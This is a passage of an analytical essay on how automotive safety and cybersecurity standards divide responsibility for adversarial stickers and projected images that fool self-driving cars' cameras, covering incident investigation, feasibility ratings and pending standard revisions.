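After a car goes on sale, the manufacturer may not know which team should investigate an incident. A passenger can report that a taxi drove through a stop sign, but not whether the cause was glare, a branch or a sticker designed to mislead the camera. The report could go to either team, because SOTIF and security monitoring both continue after the sale. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026) notes that UN Regulation No. 155 requires manufacturers to show that their cybersecurity management covers this period.

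Both investigators could close the case in good faith. The safety investigator visits the junction a week later, after a cleaner has removed the sticker, finds that the taxi reads the sign perfectly, and records the case as "not reproducible". The security investigator finds no signs of intrusion in the car's logs, because the attacker never entered the car's electronics, and records "no attack found". Dede and colleagues warn that attacks that fool sensors "can go unnoticed", and estimate that a city can restore an altered sign within hours of discovering it. Quick repair helps traffic, but it also removes evidence the investigation needs unless somebody has saved the images.

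Counting incidents by place would give a better clue. At the rate its company accepts, the taxi fleet in the earlier example would miss about 60 stop signs a year across the whole city, or one every six days. The sticker caused 108 misses at one junction in three days, which is enough to show that something is wrong there even if the motive is unknown.

But the company has to notice the misses first. Most do not cause a collision, and a driverless taxi has no driver to report them. If only two passengers complain, and each team receives one of the complaints, each team sees a single unexplained event. Dede and colleagues suggest automatic checks against maps or radio messages from outside the car, and logs that let investigators reconstruct a decision. A map check would catch the misses at any junction the map covers correctly, even if the car does not use the map for driving.

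They also propose defining an AI incident without reference to intent, as vehicle behaviour that could cause harm, whether the cause is a malicious attack or a failure in the machine-learning system. A company that used this definition could put every missed sign into one queue, save the evidence, inspect the site and decide afterwards which process applies. It would still need to ask about intent at that point, because the response depends on it. A branch covering a sign needs pruning, but a sticker computed to mislead the system may appear on other signs the next day, so the security team would want to warn the rest of the fleet.

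### Evidence from the texts and from companies

The standards' wording leaves a narrow gap, because the safety and cybersecurity teams can each defend a reading that leaves the sticker to the other. The gap affects stickers, phantoms and other scene deceptions, but hardly affects lidar spoofing, and it disappears if the company adopts the broad reading of ISO/SAE 21434.

Evidence for a gap in practice is harder to find. Dede and colleagues say that developers lack expertise in AI security and that development processes do not include security tests specific to AI components. They work with the industry and their judgement is plausible, but it dates from 2021 and they support it with reasoning rather than a survey of companies. They also wrote that the known attacks came from theory and controlled experiments. A lack of known incidents on public roads offers little reassurance, because the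 safety and security teams could both easily overlook one.

A similar problem exists between functional safety and SOTIF. Under ISO 26262, a hazard with a low enough rating gets the label QM, for "quality management", instead of a safety integrity level. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) report from their experience at the chip company Qualcomm a persistent misunderstanding that QM components cannot cause SOTIF hazards either.

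In one example, a car with hands-off motorway driving mistakes a nearby road for the motorway and offers the function to the driver. The hazard had the same moderate severity and controllability ratings in the functional safety and SOTIF analyses. The functional safety analysis also included the low exposure, so its result was QM, which adds no further safety requirement. Under SOTIF, the remaining risk needed further assessment because severity and controllability were both above zero, and a team that stopped at QM would have missed this step.

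Abbaspour and colleagues do not discuss attacks or count how many companies make the mistake. Their example still shows that a gap can arise in practice even where the standards are fairly clear, because engineers treat a correct classification under one standard as an exemption from another. Engineers could likewise classify misleading stickers as a cybersecurity issue and conclude that the safety of the intended functionality standard does not apply.

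Successful attacks on production cars are weaker evidence of a gap between the two processes than they seem. Two sticker patterns reliably fooled one car, but its maker may have known about the weakness and recorded a decision to accept the risk. Manufacturers' public replies don't reveal what their internal files contain. The joint safety and security analysis by Pavlitska and colleagues was a research exercise and did not study how companies operate.

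An auditor with access to both files could settle this for a particular car by reading the entries on computed stickers and projected images. If one file lists an owner, a test result and a reason for accepting the remaining risk, the company has made a decision, even if a poor one. If each file only refers to the other, or neither has an entry, the hazard has fallen between the two processes.

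## Do later automotive standards assign the hazard?

The auditor's job would be easier if a newer standard made one team responsible for computed stickers and projected images. Since the two standards came out, ISO has published a specification on AI in vehicles and another on automated driving, and a joint ISO/SAE group has been writing two companions to ISO/SAE 21434. To settle the matter, one of these documents would have to mention deceptive inputs, assign someone to analyse them, and specify what evidence is enough.

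### The specification for AI in vehicles

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is the most obvious candidate, because a misread sticker is usually an error by a trained model. It adapts ISO 26262 to malfunctions of AI systems and extends ISO 21448 to their functional insufficiencies. Like the 2019 SOTIF document, it is a "publicly available specification", but ISO sells the full text, and only the scope, contents list, foreword and introduction are free to read.

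Those parts do not mention adversarial inputs, attacks or cybersecurity. A table in the introduction relates the specification to five other publications but omits ISO/SAE 21434. The more detailed headings in a draft from August 2024 include "robust learning" and data unlike the training data, both of which could be relevant to stickers, but none concerns attacks. The trade site Automotive IQ, in *Understanding ISO/PAS 8800 in Vehicle Safety Systems*, writes that the specification emphasises cybersecurity measures. The paid text may contain advice on such measures, but no heading in the contents list mentions them.

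Unlike the scope of ISO 21448, the published scope of ISO/PAS 8800 does not exclude cybersecurity threats or feature abuse. It covers undesired vehicle behaviour due to "output insufficiencies" of AI elements. Misreading a stop sign as a speed limit sign fits that description whether snow or a sticker caused the error, so a safety engineer could argue that the sticker is in scope.

However, the specification does not cover hazard and risk analysis, for which ISO refers readers to ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and documents such as ISO/TS 5083. If the SOTIF team has already classed the sticker as a cybersecurity threat and excluded it, the AI team may never receive a requirement about it.

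The AI team also depends on others for its targets. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The paper finds that this has not been done for Level 3 systems, even when attacks are left out. In the taxi example, the SOTIF team had no limit for a deliberate sticker, so it would have none to pass on to the AI team.

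Abbaspour and colleagues list the sources from which ISO recommends deriving AI safety requirements: functional requirements, safety requirements already allocated to the AI system, the definition of its input space, AI safety properties, safety analyses, and insufficiencies found during operation, but not threat analysis.

The best way to include stickers is through the definition of the input space. If the team defines it as all stop signs with up to a tenth of their surface covered by anything, the model must handle a small computed sticker, and nobody has to decide whether the sticker is an attack. If the team instead lists snow, dirt and glare, the sticker is outside the input space. This choice could matter more than the wording of the scope.

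A general requirement for robustness would be less effective. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, ISO lists robustness among the properties of AI models and recommends robustness testing, redundancy and data augmentation. But the German test of a traffic-sign network showed that robustness to rain does not imply robustness to an optimised pattern. A team could test a model against conditions such as rain, record that it is robust, and never test it against optimised patterns.

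An annex of ISO/PAS 8800 gives an example of system-theoretic process analysis, the method that Shimizu and colleagues used to link sensor attacks to braking hazards. The annex headings in the draft cover unsafe control actions and their causes but don't mention attackers. A team that follows the example will still have done most of the work needed to add attackers to the analysis.

### Automated driving and cybersecurity monitoring

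In 2020, ISO published ISO/TR 4804, a technical report on automated driving with "safety and cybersecurity" in its title. ISO replaced it in 2025 with ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*. The new title omits cybersecurity, but the foreword lists "connections to cybersecurity concerns" among the main changes. ISO's registered scope for the next edition covers Level 3 and Level 4 functions and says that the document "outlines cybersecurity considerations".

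This text is also for sale, with a free preview. Its contents list mentions cybersecurity in only one heading, "Cybersecurity monitoring related to safety of ADSs" (automated driving systems). The next section starts on the same page, so this one is less than a page long. It is in the general part of the clause on operation, and the requirements and recommendations follow separately. The heading shows that ISO connects security monitoring with safety, but not what a company must monitor or whether stickers count.

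Monitoring would help if it included perception errors, such as the cluster of missed signs in the taxi example, but a system that looks only for intrusions would not detect them. PlaxidityX, which sells automotive security software, says in *New ISO/TS 5083 Safety Standard Highlights Linkage between Cybersecurity and Functional Safety* that its product flags events such as manipulated sensor data or unauthorised steering commands. A sticker does not involve either of these.

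PlaxidityX also writes that ISO/TS 5083 requires a rigorous TARA to back up safety arguments. The company sells a tool that automates TARA, and the free part of the specification does not confirm the claim. Even if the claim is correct, the sticker may still not be assigned to either the security team or the safety team. A security team that follows the narrow reading of ISO/SAE 21434 can complete its TARA without an entry for the sticker, and the safety team can then cite that TARA as evidence.

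UL 4600, a US standard for the safety of autonomous products, is more direct. A company following it is expected to consider malicious interference in its *safety case*, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. Pavlitska and colleagues note that the standard explicitly identifies adversarial vulnerabilities of neural networks, so a safety team that follows it would struggle to leave out the sticker just because someone placed it on purpose.

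### Assurance levels for cybersecurity

PAS 8475, the first companion to ISO/SAE 21434, introduces two tools for a security team that has already identified a threat. One is the *cybersecurity assurance level* (CAL), which determines how thoroughly the team must carry out its work. An annex to ISO/SAE 21434 already describes the concept of CALs. According to *Overview of PAS 8475* (Lightman, 2025), the draft has three levels: basic, intermediate and advanced.

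The team assigns an assurance level to each cybersecurity goal. According to *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives* (Wooderson, 2026), the level depends on the impact of the related threat scenario and on the attack vector, the route by which the attacker reaches the target. The requirements derived from the goal inherit its level, as do the components that must meet them. If the team finds no threat scenario for the sticker, it has no goal to assign a level to.

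A high level would not make the team search harder for missing threats either. *Updates on Activities in PWI 8475 CAL/TAF PAS* (Krzeszewski, 2024) lists the parts of ISO/SAE 21434 to which the levels do not apply, including the TARA and clause 8, under which the team decides whether a weakness is a vulnerability. The disagreement about stickers arises in these two steps.

Under the broad reading, the sticker gets a level, but it may be too low. A crash has severe impact, but the team might classify the sticker as a physical attack, which ISO/SAE 21434's simplest feasibility method rates as the hardest kind to carry out. The team may also consider other lasting factors if it justifies them. Krzeszewski's examples assign the highest risk to a radio unit connected to parts with direct internet access, and the lowest to a unit isolated by a secure gateway. A gateway can filter messages between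 networks but not what the camera sees. Krzeszewski also lists exposure and the operating environment, which a team could use to argue for a higher level.

These levels have the advantage of being stable. Lightman says they should rest on stable factors rather than directly on risk, which can change over time. When somebody publishes a working sticker pattern, the feasibility rating jumps but the assurance level stays the same. A company that chose a high level at the start would already have done the thorough testing.

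The levels may also determine who checks the work. Wooderson presents a proposal under which a cybersecurity assessment at the intermediate level needs an assessor who is outside the team and reports to a different direct superior. At the advanced level, the assessor must be independent of the whole department in management, resources and release authority. The assessor would also have to read the SOTIF file to find out whether anyone is responsible for the hazard created by the sticker.

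### A target for how hard the attack must be

The second tool in PAS 8475 is *targeted attack feasibility* (TAF), the feasibility rating an attack should have after the company has added its protections. TAF 1 means medium feasibility, TAF 2 low and TAF 3 very low. In Lightman's example, a carmaker gives a supplier a target of TAF 1 for the communication pathway to a component, without revealing the design of the rest of the system.

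This could provide the threshold for deliberate deception that the SOTIF method lacks. A carmaker could require that hiding a stop sign from the camera with a sticker have low feasibility, regardless of how often people put up stickers.

The difficulty is proving that the camera meets the target. Low feasibility requires at least 20 points on the scale in ISO/SAE 21434's annex. Suppose the supplier hires an expert (6 points) who uses public information (0), a cheap printer (0) and a sign with easy access (1), for a subtotal of 7. The total then depends on how long the attack takes:

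| Time needed to develop and carry out the attack | Points for time | Total | Feasibility | Meets TAF 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to a month | 4 | 11 | High | No |
| More than a month, up to six months | 17 | 24 | Low | Yes |

If the expert tries for a month and fails, the supplier can argue that the camera meets the target, but the evidence is weak because another expert might be faster. If somebody later publishes a pattern that works on this camera, the total falls to 1, as in the taxi example, and the camera no longer meets the target. A contract that uses TAF for stickers should therefore specify the assumed attacker, how long the testers must try, and what happens when a new pattern appears.

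ISO/IEC 18045, a general method for evaluating IT security, uses a table with the same five factors. According to a proposal for a new standard on the website of the British standards body BSI, evaluators cannot apply this table to deep learning without modification or additional guidance, because it contains no specific information about attacks on deep learning. A TAF rating that relies on the same factors would have the same weakness.

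Wooderson (2025), in *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*, expects TAF to appear in an informative annex, so a company could conform to PAS 8475 without using it.

### Would the new testing guidance find a sticker?

The other companion, TR 8477, covers cybersecurity validation and *verification*, which checks that a product meets its requirements. Wooderson calls the existing requirements for both in ISO/SAE 21434 "very high-level". TR 8477 is a technical report, so it will set no requirements. It concentrates on what the checks should achieve and will refer to a separate SAE document, J3322, for testing methods.

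One planned topic is how to confirm assumptions. This could help a company that has accepted the risk of stickers because it assumes an attacker would need inside knowledge of its model. The car-park experiment with commercial cars contradicts that assumption for at least one car. A validation team could repeat such a test on its own car.

The example tests in the draft of PAS 8475 mostly suit conventional software. Wooderson lists interface tests, penetration tests, static analysis and *fuzz testing*, in which a tester feeds a system many random or malformed inputs. Random inputs are a poor way to find an adversarial sticker. If one in a billion random patterns hid the sign, a million tests would have about a 0.1% chance of finding one. An attacker's algorithm instead repeatedly adjusts a pattern according to how a model responds.

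Two items on the list, *error guessing* and *requirements-based tests*, are more promising. Error guessing means choosing test cases from knowledge or experience, so the tests could include published sticker and phantom attacks. Requirements-based tests would also cover stickers if there were a requirement about them.

Both documents are late. In December 2024, Krzeszewski expected them around October 2025, and a year later Wooderson expected them in early 2026. DIN, the German standards institute, lists a July 2026 draft of PAS 8475. Its entry for TR 8477 shows only an approved project, but the group was preparing a ballot on the draft in December 2025, so the entry may be out of date.

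### What the revisions would change

ISO and SAE are revising, or plan to revise, all four published documents:

| Document | Current text | Status of the revision | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | June 2022 | Marked for revision in October 2025; working draft since July 2026 | ISO, ISO |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | December 2024 | Marked for revision in February 2026 | ISO |
| ISO/TS 5083 | April 2025 | New edition registered in December 2025 | ISO |
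| ISO/SAE 21434 | August 2021 | Under review; work on a second edition planned to start in 2026 | BSI, Krzeszewski |

The new edition of ISO/SAE 21434 will not change the boundary between safety of the intended functionality and cybersecurity if the working group keeps to its plan. According to Krzeszewski, the group has decided on "no change in scope or structure" and will leave out systems external to the vehicle, referring to other standards for them. Supporters of the narrow reading might cite this exclusion, although a road sign is hardly a "system" in this sense.

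Two smaller changes could still help, though Krzeszewski's plan mentions neither. The group plans to merge TR 8477 into the standard, update the organisational requirements in clause 5 as needed, and provide at least two examples of TARA so that companies do not treat a single one as a blueprint. One of these examples could cover a sticker in front of a camera and name the asset and the compromised property, which would show engineers how to apply the broad reading. SOTIF could also be added to the related disciplines in clause 5, which would take only one word.

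ISO's work on AI leaves more room for a new approach. ISO dropped a plan to revise ISO/PAS 8800 as a two-part specification and is now preparing a series of full international standards. It received the proposal for *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026), on general requirements, in March and registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026), on definitions and concepts, in October.

The scope of the series refers to undesired behaviour "due to AI errors", which replaces the longer phrase about output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. The registered scope does not define an AI error. If Part 1 defines it by the output alone, a misread sign will count as an AI error whether or not somebody caused it deliberately. If the definition excludes errors that an attacker provokes, the present division will continue.

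Worked examples could also clarify how the standards assign the hazard. DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026) describes a project, begun in June, to write a technical report on applying the specification. DIN does not list the use cases, so it is unclear whether any will involve an altered sign.

### Proposals for a shared requirement

In their published plans, the committees do not propose moving the boundary between SOTIF and cybersecurity, but individual researchers and testers have suggested ways to work across it. The joint analysis by Pavlitska and colleagues produced two very similar goals for neural network robustness. The safety goal is to keep perception robust against adversarial manipulation of sensor inputs or the environment, and the security goal is to avoid perception errors caused by manipulated input. A company could combine these into one requirement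 for its perception team.

In *AI Cybersecurity in the Automotive Ecosystem*, Jorge Wallace Ruiz of the testing company DEKRA, a member of the ISO working group on automotive cybersecurity, lists "evasion" among several security threats to AI. His example is a modified speed-limit sign that software reads as a stop sign. He proposes requiring that an adversarial pattern within a given "perturbation boundary" not raise the prediction error above a given limit. The evaluator would specify the pattern, boundary and limit.

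The requirement would belong to SESIP, a scheme for evaluating the security of components in connected devices. At level 2, evaluators would use random changes or publicly available tools. At level 3, they would use state-of-the-art attacks designed for the application, and levels 4 and 5 would require formal or semi-formal arguments that the model is robust. Like TAF, the requirement gives the team a threshold that does not depend on how often attacks happen. It also specifies what the model must withstand, whereas TAF describes the attacker's effort.

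The choice of boundary will determine whether the test covers stickers. Many laboratory experiments allow a small change to every pixel, for example up to 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. A sticker changes fewer pixels but can change each one much more. One that covers 5% of a 64-by-64-pixel picture changes only about 205 of the 4,096 pixels, but it can turn white into black. A camera could therefore pass a test limited to small changes and still misread a sign with a strip of tape on it.

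The evaluation may also cover only the model and the software immediately around it. A carmaker that buys a certified camera would still have to test how the car combines the camera's output with its map and other sensors. Wallace Ruiz says a catalogue of attack methods for AI is among the things still missing. Without one, two laboratories could test the same camera with different patterns and disagree about whether it passes.
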